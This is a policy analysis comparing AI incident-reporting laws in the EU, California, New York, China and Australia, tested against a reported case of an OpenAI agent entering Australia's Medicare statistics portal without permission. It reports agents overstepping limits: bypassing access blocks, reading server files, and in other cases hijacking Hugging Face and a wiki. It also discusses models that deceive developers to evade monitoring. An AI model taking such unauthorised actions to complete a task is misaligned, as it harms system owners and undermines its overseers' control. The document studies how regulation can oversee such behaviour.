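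The Code is voluntary, however, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. Companies that do not sign must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means. In *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*, Digital Policy Alert describes an optional form that the Commission issued in November 2025 as a way to show compliance with Article 55.

Even for signatories, the Code's deadlines are weaker than statutory ones. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, notes that such codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption that a company has complied. Suppose a signatory reports a cyberattack on the ninth day, when the Code allows five. To fine it, the Commission would have to show that nine days was an "undue delay" under the Act. The Code's limit would be good evidence, since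 most of the relevant companies accepted it. A court could still disagree, though much less easily if the limit were in Article 55.

### What counts as serious

Under the Act's definition, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm observes that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague. In *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, Euractiv likewise found the Act not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be.

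The Code covers cybersecurity breaches, but the Act's list does not include them. If the two conflict, the Act's definitions prevail. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a software company's servers and copies its source code. Under the Code, the AI developer would have five days to report the breach, but it could argue that the Act required no report because copying the source code did no serious harm to property. That argument would be much weaker if the agent had copied customers' personal records, because data protection is a fundamental right in EU law.

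Herbosch (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. He considers an incident involving OpenAI and the AI model host Hugging Face reportable under the Act, but warns that future incidents may not be.

Whether the duty covers unreleased models is also disputable. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But the Code provides for reports "along the entire model lifecycle", which the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat as starting with the main training run. If an unreleased model escaped from a test environment, its developer could rely on the definition, while the Commission would rely on its guidelines. In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers were contesting the Act's reach after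 the AI Office began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic.

The Code defines near misses as situations in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. It calls for data on them only where they seem connected to an incident the company is already reporting. Australia's rapid review went further, calling for the government to encourage reports of near misses as well.

### Fines, and a year without them

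The penalty is the strongest part of the European duty. Under *Article 101*, the Act's provision on fines, the European Commission can fine a general-purpose model provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently breaking the rules. For a company with turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount.

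Developers have had to meet the Article 55 duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them or impose penalties until 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but this exception probably matters little because frontier developers replace their models so often.

Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists the European Commission's new powers as investigating, ordering corrective measures and imposing fines. The Commission can also demand access to a model for testing, or have it withdrawn from the market. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls technical discussions with developers "a first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where discussions are not enough.

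Discussions make sense for a dispute about whether a company has tested its model properly, because both sides may learn something, but they suit a missed report less well. If the Commission usually responds to late reports with a conversation, companies will have less reason to decide quickly in doubtful cases. However, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within three weeks of gaining its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

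### High-risk systems wait until 2027

The EU AI Act's other reporting duty, in *Article 73*, covers high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The statute itself sets deadlines of 15 days in general, 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The company reports to the authority in the member state where the incident happened, and may send an incomplete report first. Until it has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect later investigation of the cause.

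This provision is better drafted than Article 55, because a company can find its deadline in the Act itself. But no company can be required to report under it yet, because the July 2026 amendments postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. Those rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys.

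The amendments postponed Article 73 only indirectly. No AI system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, according to a 2025 working paper by the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, accordingly gives December 2027 and August 2028 as the start dates for reporting. The duty to report incidents with hiring software will therefore begin 16 months later than planned.

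The EU gave two main reasons for the postponement. The technical standards that would help companies comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise them. The European Commission also missed the 2 August 2025 deadline that Article 73 set for its guidance on reporting serious incidents. Its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* shows that it was still consulting on a draft that autumn.

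Europe's delay arose because its AI rules needed standards and authorities that did not exist. It had nothing to do with data-centre policy, which critics fear would cause delay in a combined Australian bill. The frontier duties stayed on schedule because they are in a different chapter, with their own start date and a regulator already in place. Keeping the incident reporting duty independent of the slower parts of an Australian bill may therefore matter more than keeping it out of a bill about data centres.

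The amendments also changed who receives some reports. When one company develops both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it, it will usually report incidents to the AI Office, which passes the reports to a national authority. A developer whose own hiring tool fails in six countries would then notify one office instead of six. Companies that build on someone else's model will generally still report to national authorities, as will companies whose systems help run critical infrastructure.

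### European data centres report under energy law

Under the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023, owners and operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must report each year on matters such as energy use, water use, waste heat and renewable power. National governments set the penalties. The threshold is one-sixtieth of the 30 MW figure in the Australian proposals, and a 500-kilowatt site could hold only about 390 of the H100-type chips used in the earlier calculation.

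A low threshold is sensible for energy statistics because many small sites together use a lot of power. It would be an even worse trigger for AI governance duties than a 30 MW threshold, since it also covers many hospitals and web hosts. The AI Act's reporting duties and fines do not depend on the low threshold.

The Commission also plans a Cloud and AI Development Act, which it announced in April 2025 as part of an effort to at least triple Europe's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, partly through faster permits. Governments may debate the act for a long time, but the duties in Article 55 already apply. Europe is thus the clearest case of a separate AI regime operating while data-centre policy is still being developed.

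### California's definition of an incident

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and the definition doesn't mention a building or a place of training. The act would very probably cover a developer in Texas that sells access in California. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million including affiliated companies, have additional duties, including publishing a safety framework.

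The act's 15-day and 24-hour deadlines apply to critical safety incidents, which are any of four things:

1. someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
3. the developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury;
4. a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

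A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, through certain kinds of behaviour, such as help with biological weapons or an unsupervised cyberattack. These thresholds make the definition very narrow. If an agent escaped from a test, broke into an insurer's network and caused $30 million of damage without hurting anyone, the damage would be 3% of the catastrophic figure. The company would probably not have to report the incident unless the agent had also deceived its developer in the way the fourth item describes. It would not have to report the theft of a frontier model's parameters either, until somebody was injured as a result.

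The fourth item is the most useful for early warning because it does not require an injury. It also requires the hardest judgement, because the company itself initially decides whether a model's deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

SB 53 covers unreleased models more clearly than the EU's Act. An incident report must state whether the incident involved internal use of a frontier model, so a developer cannot easily argue that the duty to report begins at release. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The office must also give the public a way to report incidents, so that it depends less on developers for information.

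The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can seek it. This is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, and trivial for the largest developers. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but the civil penalty applies only to large ones. A new company that had raised enough money to train a frontier model but had little revenue would have to report incidents to an authority by a deadline, but would face no fine under the law for missing it.

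### A computing project in the same act

SB 53 also includes infrastructure policy. It sets up a consortium to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and others, and calls for a report on the design by 1 January 2027. The work depends on funding from the legislature.

SB 53 counts as a joined statute under the shared-title test, but joining the CalCompute computing cluster to the safety duties has no practical effect. The two have different triggers and fall under different agencies. A company can owe an incident report without using the cluster, and using it creates no extra safety duty. The deadlines and penalties would stay the same if the legislature never funded CalCompute.

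SB 53's predecessor, SB 1047, linked AI duties more closely to data-centre policy. It would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down those customers' use of that power. Heim and colleagues proposed a similar scheme for compute providers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, and SB 53 left out the duties on cluster operators.

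The earlier bill also set a 72-hour reporting deadline and defined an incident more broadly. Theft of a model's parameters could have counted if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one had been injured. California's lawmakers ended up with a narrower duty and a longer deadline, although they did not have to settle a dispute about household power bills in either bill. A separate AI bill has its own opponents, who can bargain over definitions as effectively as energy companies can.

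### New York's 72 hours

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act passed the state legislature in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes that brought much of it closer to SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

New York will require large frontier developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. California allows 15 days, but counts from when the developer discovers the incident. After discovery, a company's lawyers may take time to determine whether the event meets the legal definition. If a developer discovers an incident on 1 June and classifies it the same day, its report is due by 4 June in New York and by 16 June in California. If classification takes three weeks, the New York deadline becomes 25 June, which is later than California's.

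An office within the Department of Financial Services will oversee the act. The department is an unusual choice for AI safety because it supervises banks and insurers. However, since 2017 it has required them to report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours, so it knows how to receive urgent notices and question companies about late ones. It has less experience judging whether a model has tried to evade its developer's controls, so the new office will need staff who can do this.

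The negotiations also reduced the maximum penalties. The bill that the legislature passed allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the final limits are $1 million and $3 million. The Attorney General can seek these penalties in court from developers that fail to report or make false statements. As in California, frontier developers can easily afford the fines, so bad publicity and the risk of a lawsuit will probably matter more.

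### Two federal texts and the state duties

Congress can override state law, a power known as pre-emption. A federal act could therefore remove the reporting duties in California and New York and replace them with weaker ones or with nothing.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in a testing programme run by the Department of Energy. A company that released a system without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The bill focuses on testing before release and, as introduced, has no clause overriding state law, so state reporting duties would continue. Although the energy department would run the programme, no one's duties would depend on electricity use. The department is a reasonable choice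 because its national laboratories have large computers and experience of testing weapons.

The draft published in October 2026 takes a different approach to state law. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), Politico obtained a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

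The leaked draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, so the published version doesn't reliably show which state duties would survive. A clause that displaced only state rules on testing might leave the incident deadlines in place, but one that displaced all state rules on frontier safety would remove them. New York's deadline would then end before it had led to any reports.

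SB 53 provides a less drastic way to avoid duplicate reports. California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative if its incident reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that declares it will follow the federal version has one set of reporting rules to follow, and California can still enforce them because breaking them violates the state act. Australia could use a similar clause to accept reports that companies have already written for California or the EU.

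### China's standard that is also law

China spreads its AI governance duties over several regulations and standards. It provides the best example of technical standards that bind companies directly, which is what an engineer might take the name "Australian Standards for AI" to mean. The two main kinds of Chinese national standards are GB/T standards, which are recommendations, and GB standards, which are mandatory. Under the Standardisation Law, a company may not sell or provide products and services that fail to meet a mandatory standard.

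GB 45438-2025, in force since 1 September 2025, is a mandatory standard for labelling AI-generated content. Some labels must be visible or audible to people, and others go into a file's metadata, the information stored with the file about its origin. A regulator can check the size of a visible label on an image by measuring it. The text's height must be at least 5% of the length of the image's shortest side, so a 1,500 by 1,000 pixel image needs lettering at least 50 pixels high.

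The standard took effect on the same day as the regulation it works with, the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content. The measures determine which services must label content and what platforms must do when they find unlabelled material. The standard sets out the technical method for labelling. Penalties come from other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law. So even a standard that is mandatory in its own right relies on legislation for some of the five elements.

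Labelling suits a technical standard because compliance can be checked in the finished file. Incident reporting depends on facts such as when a company learned of a problem, and China put it in regulations rather than a standard. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) identifies two AI-specific duties. Article 14 of the 2023 measures on generative AI services requires providers that find illegal content to promptly stop generating it, correct the problem and inform the authorities. The 2023 rules on deep synthesis, which includes deepfakes, require a "timely" report of illegal or harmful content.

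Neither of these duties specifies a number of hours, and both mainly concern content. A model that disabled its own monitoring without producing anything illegal for a user might not fall under either. The generative AI measures apply only to services offered to the public in China, so they exclude a model that a company is still developing.

China's cybersecurity rules have much tighter deadlines. Under reporting measures that took effect on 1 November 2025, operators of critical information infrastructure have one hour to report a relatively serious incident, and most other network operators have four. These duties apply to whoever runs the affected network. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's network and caused a serious enough incident, the hospital would have to report it within hours, but the rules would not clearly require the agent's developer to do anything if the developer's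 own network was unharmed. Australia's critical infrastructure rules have the same gap.

### What a separate law leaves unsettled

Writing a separate law has not reliably made duties arrive sooner. In California, companies had to comply with SB 53 a year after Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in January 2025. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not fine a frontier developer until August 2026. In New York, more than 18 months will have passed between the legislature's vote and the first day a company can owe a report. Korea's combined act took almost three years from the first consolidated bill to its start date, which puts it in the middle of this range.

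The definitions of an incident remain the larger problem. California's duty mostly covers deaths and catastrophes, the EU's depends on a list of harms that does not mention cyberattacks, and China's AI rules concentrate on illegal content. Vietnam's separate AI law has a wider definition, but Korea also has a broad draft definition under a combined act. How broad a definition is evidently depends on what lawmakers feared and what companies could negotiate, so an Australian government that separated its safety duties from the power and water rules would still have to decide whether an agent's harmless but unauthorised break-in is an incident.

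The table compares the European, American and Chinese rules.

| Country or state | Statute | Regulator | Trigger | Reporting duty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: frontier models | AI Act, Article 55; enforceable since August 2026 | AI Office | Placing a model with systemic risk on the EU market; presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary Code | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
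| EU: high-risk systems | AI Act, Article 73; effective from December 2027 or August 2028 | National authorities; AI Office for some systems | Placing a high-risk system on the EU market | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringement | Fines under the AI Act |
| EU: data centres | Energy Efficiency Directive, 2023 | National energy authorities | At least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment | Annual energy and water data; no AI incidents | Set by each member state |
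| California | SB 53, in force January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services; Attorney General enforces | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours for imminent danger to life or of serious injury | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| New York | RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General enforces | Being a large developer of frontier models | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
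| China: labelling | GB 45438-2025 and labelling measures, in force September 2025 | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | Providing AI-generated content services in China | None; the duty is to label content | Under other laws |
| China: AI services | Generative AI measures, 2023 | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | Offering generative AI to the public in China | Illegal content, "promptly" | Under other laws |
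| China: networks | Cybersecurity incident reporting measures, in force November 2025 | Cyberspace Administration, police and sector authorities | Operating a network in China | One hour for critical infrastructure; four for most others | Under the Cybersecurity Law and related rules |

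## One incident tested against each regime: the OpenAI agent and Australia's Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and OpenAI told the government in September. No law then in force clearly required it to tell them. Under the foreign laws that come closest, the report would have gone to officials in California or Brussels. Australia's November proposal would very probably have required OpenAI to tell Australia, although the proposal still has no deadline.

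No court or regulator has ruled on whether any of these regimes covers the incident, so the answers below are interpretations of the texts. OpenAI's lawyers could contest several of them.

### From a research task to a public inbox

OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal where researchers look up totals for health spending and drug subsidies. The agent got in without permission and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

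| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security team finds the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The team confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
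| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |
| 24 September | Albanese makes the incident public | 97 |
| 29 September | OpenAI publishes an apology | 102 |

Officials usually date the access to 18 June, which it still was in the United States.

OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice what its agent had done and at least another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. It found the incident only because, after its agents attacked several other platforms during testing in July, it reviewed what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) dates the discovery to around 11 August, a day earlier than the tabled documents do.

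OpenAI sent its 10 September notice to an address that Services Australia keeps for cyber-security tip-offs from the public. OpenAI reported a "security vulnerability", disclosed that one of its models had used it, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours. A company could have met a 24-hour reporting deadline by writing to that inbox, but its report might have gone unread for more than 24 hours.

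The government then took until about 19 September to tell the officials who coordinate its response to cyber incidents. The government was responsible for this part of the delay. A penalty for OpenAI would not have shortened it, but a law naming a single contact point staffed around the clock probably would have.

OpenAI apologised for both the breach and its slow response. "We also should have handled our response better," the company said in a statement quoted in ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Jason Kwon later apologised to the parliamentary inquiry.

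### What the agent reached

Albanese at first said that no personal information "is believed to have been accessed at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). Later that day, his deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" because the agent had reached aggregated medical statistics and no individual's medical data, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). The information the agent took has since become public.

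Marles also said that the system "has not been in any way compromised". This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's email, in which the company disclosed that the model had read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had deleted anything, taken credentials or kept a way back in, so Marles was right that it left no known lasting damage. But an outsider that can write files to a government server has compromised it in the ordinary sense of the word.

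According to Bot Mutiny, the Guardian reported that the agent also accessed three other systems in June. Officials have given far less detail about those systems, so the test below uses only the facts about the portal.

### Rules for Australian sites would have missed it

OpenAI's agent reached the portal over the internet, very probably from servers abroad, and no official has suggested otherwise. A duty on Australian data centres would therefore not have bound the company. The only Australian site involved was the one that housed the portal, and its operator could not have known that a visitor to a public website was an AI agent acting without authorisation.

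The incident-reporting condition in the September consultation paper's "Conditions for AI training" came closer to covering this incident, because it applied to training. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reported that the model acted during training, and PM&C described a non-public model on "an internet research task". These descriptions are compatible because companies train agents on practice tasks. The condition might well have required a report if OpenAI had trained this model in Sydney, but it would not have applied if the training took place in Texas.

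A government could approve a site on the broader condition that the company agrees to report any incident, anywhere in the world, that affects Australian systems. This would have worked in June only if OpenAI had already needed such an approval and accepted the terms.

Politicians nonetheless linked the breach to data centres almost immediately. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported closer scrutiny of data-centre approvals after the breach, and possible laws in 2027 covering breach reporting and data-centre oversight. The Greens senator Mehreen Faruqi called for a moratorium on data-centre development until AI regulation was in place, saying that AI companies "will respond to strength".

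A moratorium might put some pressure on OpenAI if the company wants Australian capacity badly enough. But it would not have kept the agent out of the portal, and Australian landlords with no connection to OpenAI would have borne much of the cost.

### Australia's November proposal

The November plan fits the facts best. It would apply to frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia, and OpenAI sells its products to Australian customers. These companies would have to notify the government "rapidly" of "misaligned behavior", according to ABC News, and OpenAI told Information Age that its models had taken "actions we did not intend". Under that wording, OpenAI would very probably have owed the Australian government a report.

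A company could still dispute the word "misaligned". Dana McKay, a computing academic at RMIT University in Melbourne, called it "a bit disingenuous" in this case, because developers build these models to overcome obstacles. A company could use McKay's criticism to argue that an agent which pushed past a barrier to finish its task was doing roughly what its training had rewarded. Drafters could avoid that argument by making unauthorised access to someone else's computer reportable, whatever anyone intended.

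Timing is the weaker part of the proposal because "rapidly" sets no fixed deadline. OpenAI could say that it spent the 29 days after documenting the incident checking billions of runs and working out whom to contact. The government would probably win that dispute, but a 72-hour deadline in the law would avoid it.

Officials have not said whether the planned laws would have applied, and Albanese avoided the question in November. He could have given different answers for the access and the wait from August to September, which the government's plan treats separately. The access might have breached a duty to manage serious risks or maintain security controls, while the wait might have breached the duty to notify.

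### Australian laws that bind the victim

Australian privacy law requires organisations and federal agencies to report a data breach to the privacy regulator and the people affected if it involves personal information and is "likely to result in serious harm" to someone the information is about. ANAO, the national audit office, cites 1,113 such reports from business and government in 2024. Totals for drug subsidies do not identify patients, so Services Australia would not have had to report this breach.

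The duty doesn't apply to OpenAI either, but for a different reason. It falls on the body that holds the information and loses control of it, and OpenAI's agent was the intruder.

The critical infrastructure rules also place duties on the victim, and a statistics website for researchers is unlikely to count as a "critical infrastructure asset". *Cyber Security Legislative Package*, an advocacy page on Australia's cyber-security bills, asks the government to extend one type of these assets, the "critical data storage or processing asset", to include AI systems and models. That change would help if someone stole or sabotaged a model, but it would do little here because the incident harmed the portal and left OpenAI's model working normally.

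Both laws also depend on the victim knowing about the breach. Services Australia apparently did not know until it opened OpenAI's email, so even a one-hour reporting deadline for victims would have led to no report in June, July or August.

### California, Europe and Korea

California's SB 53 covers OpenAI and its internal models, but losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes "death or bodily injury", and nobody was hurt.

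The act's provision on models that deceive their developers fits slightly better, but it applies only if the deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". CNA reported that the model "bypassed safeguards during training", while the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, describes it as bypassing repeated access blocks. If all of those barriers were the portal's, the model may not have deceived its developer. If some were OpenAI's, the company would still have had to judge whether a break-in at a statistics website showed such an increase in risk, and it could reasonably have decided that it did not.

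The case is closer under the EU's AI Act. The most relevant type of serious incident is "serious harm to property", and copying health statistics that later became public fits that description poorly. A breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights is also unlikely, because the agent took no personal data. The earlier dispute over unreleased models matters too, because this model was not on the market.

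The voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, is more demanding because it sets a five-day limit for reporting a "serious cybersecurity breach". Unauthorised entry to a government server looks like a cyberattack, but whether this one was serious is debatable. Ministers called its effects minor but also treated it as a matter for the prime minister to raise with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. If it was serious, OpenAI's first report was due on 17 August. The grace period would not have protected OpenAI, because the European Commission had gained the power to fine companies like it 15 days earlier.

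South Korea's 24-hour rule was still a draft in August, and an intrusion into Australian health statistics does not clearly meet its definition of a safety incident. The act also covers foreign conduct only if it affects the Korean market, and an unreleased model in an Australian portal has no obvious effect there.

The last column of the table shows the deadline that would have applied if the incident had qualified, assuming it was discovered on 12 August.

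| Regime | Deciding words or condition | Report required? | From whom, to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on Australian data centres | A site in Australia | No | Site operator; authority not chosen | None set |
| Condition on training in Australia | "Conditions for AI training" | No, if OpenAI trained the model abroad | Company training in Australia; authority not chosen | None set |
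| Australia's November 2026 proposal | "Misaligned behavior"; "rapidly" | Very probably | OpenAI to the Australian government | None set |
| Australian privacy law | "Likely to result in serious harm" | No | Services Australia to the privacy regulator and affected people | Depends on when the agency knew |
| Australian critical infrastructure law | "Critical infrastructure asset" | Probably not | Asset operator to the Australian Signals Directorate | Depends on when the operator knew |
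| SB 53 | "Death or bodily injury"; "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Probably not | OpenAI to California's Office of Emergency Services | 27 August |
| EU AI Act | "Serious harm to property" | Doubtful | OpenAI to the AI Office | "Without undue delay" |
| EU Code of Practice | "Serious cybersecurity breach" | Arguable | OpenAI to the AI Office | 17 August |
| South Korea's draft notice | Risk to life, safety or fundamental rights; serious harm to public safety | Probably not; not yet in force | OpenAI to the science ministry | 13 August |

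### Training, access and knowledge in different places

OpenAI very probably trained the model in one country, the agent acted on a server in another, and for at least 29 days only the company knew what had happened. A condition on training sites applies in the country that hosts the training, while a rule for operators applies in the victim's country and has no effect until the victim knows about the incident. Only a duty on the developer would have produced a report in August, because nobody else had the information.

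Even when the developer has a duty to report, the report can go to the wrong government. If the Medicare incident had met California's definition, OpenAI could have fully complied by telling the state's Office of Emergency Services. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's rules would have required it to tell Services Australia, whose server had a security hole that other intruders could have found. PM&C's terms of reference for the rapid review mention Australia's work on "common standards for safety incident reporting" between countries. An agreement to pass reports on to the affected country would solve much of this problem, but only for incidents that the first country's law covered.

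The November trigger also has a gap. It would cover OpenAI because the company sells products in Australia, but the incident involved an internal model doing research and had nothing to do with those sales. If an agent trained by a developer with no Australian customers entered the same portal, the developer might not have to report it, because the developer did not "operate" in the country.

Parliament could close the gap by adding a second trigger for any frontier developer whose model enters a computer system in Australia without permission. This trigger would be hard to enforce against a company with no Australian revenue. But it would still give that company a clear address and deadline, and some companies comply with laws even when nobody can easily fine them.

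### How far one case can settle a design

It would be unwise to base a national law on a single break-in that did little harm. The developer was a well-known American company that already did business in Australia, searched its own records and eventually admitted the break-in. Other failures will differ. For example, a criminal might use a public model to attack a hospital, and the developer might have less evidence of the attack than the police.

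But similar incidents are no longer unusual. PBS reported that Anthropic had disclosed three occasions when its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The July attack on Hugging Face also began with OpenAI agents in a test environment. OpenAI has notified "dozens of third parties" about unwanted activity by its models, according to Information Age. These reports don't show how often such incidents happen, because companies find and disclose only some of them.

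OpenAI could also have waited just as long to tell Australia about a far worse breach without clearly breaking any of these reporting rules. Suppose the agent had copied the medical records of 10,000 Australians. Services Australia would very probably have had to notify the privacy regulator and the patients, but only after it learned of the breach, which it did in September. SB 53 would still not have applied, because stealing records causes no physical injury. The EU's fundamental-rights category covers breaches of EU law, which would not usually protect Australian patients' records held in Australia.

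Changing where OpenAI trained the model makes more difference. If OpenAI had trained the agent at a large site near Melbourne, a training condition and an operating trigger would both have covered the breach, and the case would give no reason to prefer either. The case is evidence against relying on a training condition because most frontier training happens outside Australia. If most of it moved to Australia, the argument would weaken, but it would still apply to every developer that kept training abroad.

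### A duty to report cannot find the incident

Reporting duties usually run from discovery, and OpenAI did not discover this incident for most of the time Australia was unaware of it. Up to 54 of the 83 days before the email (about 65%) passed before the company's security team documented what had happened. A 15-day limit would have required a report by day 69, and a 24-hour limit by day 55. The shorter limit is better, but the choice between them matters less here than how long the company took to notice the incident.

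iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cited sources who said OpenAI did not notice the Hugging Face attack for a week. In August, Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI's admission that "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response. OpenAI also acknowledged that the models, which it was evaluating internally, lacked the type of safeguards it uses for public models.

Any monitoring duty alongside the reporting duty would therefore have to cover training and internal tests, when a model may have internet access and weaker safeguards. Parliament could also start the reporting period when the company should reasonably have known about the incident, but a regulator would then have to prove what a competent company would have noticed, and when.

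A badly designed reporting duty could lead companies to detect fewer incidents. OpenAI chose to search its old records and found incidents that nobody outside had reported. If each discovery brought a penalty for the original breach, a company's lawyers might advise it to search less thoroughly. The protections that the rapid review suggested exploring would help, as would a legal duty to keep the records and review them periodically.

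A company may also detect an incident and not report it. In September Fortune (2026) described a swarm of OpenAI agents that had hijacked a German wiki site earlier in the year. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the swarm for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet; OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured them. If the employees' account is right, the company knew about the incident but lacked a duty to report it by a short deadline.

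### The debate over prosecution

For a few days in September, a criminal case seemed possible. Albanese said the government's inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could be charged, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). He also said there would "obviously be legal consequences". Marles said a taskforce would investigate whether the breach was illegal and whether current laws were adequate.

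The AI researcher Toby Walsh thought Australia "ought to be prosecuting the company" and described its cyber-security as woeful. McKay argued that letting the hack go unchallenged would set "a poor social precedent", because more attacks like it were likely.

Walsh said OpenAI could easily have prevented the breach, for instance by disconnecting the agent's computer from the internet. But the agent couldn't have done its task offline, because it had to research medical spending online. Walsh made a stronger point when he asked why a company that gives agents internet access had such poor oversight of how they used it.

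Poor oversight is not necessarily a crime under existing law. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer at Sutton Laurence King, pointed to the federal offence of "unauthorised access to, or modification of, restricted data" but did not say whether OpenAI had committed it. An agent is not a legal person, so it cannot legally have intent or knowledge. Prosecutors would have to prove that the person or company that deployed it had the required intent or knowledge. Hattie thought this would be "very difficult" if the agent did something its operator had neither directed nor foreseen.

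By November, the Guardian had reported that OpenAI would not face criminal penalties over the incident, while ABC News reported that it was still unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law. When journalists asked Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not respond directly, according to Information Age.

The proposed "failure to prevent" offence would probably not change this, because new offences normally apply only to later conduct. A conviction for the break-in would also have covered only what the agent did in June. It would not have punished OpenAI for waiting from August to September, because no Australian law clearly set the company a reporting deadline.

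## What reporting duties have produced so far

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, had been in force for six months when a swarm of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, the AI model host, in July 2026. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for mandatory reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Most of what the public knows about the attack came from OpenAI, outside researchers it had invited, and Hugging Face.

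### California's confidential channel

Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a secure portal for SB 53 reports. Developers can use it to report critical safety incidents and submit summaries of their risk assessments, and members of the public can also submit reports. A developer in California therefore has a clear place to send reports, which OpenAI apparently lacked when it wrote to an Australian tip-off inbox in September.

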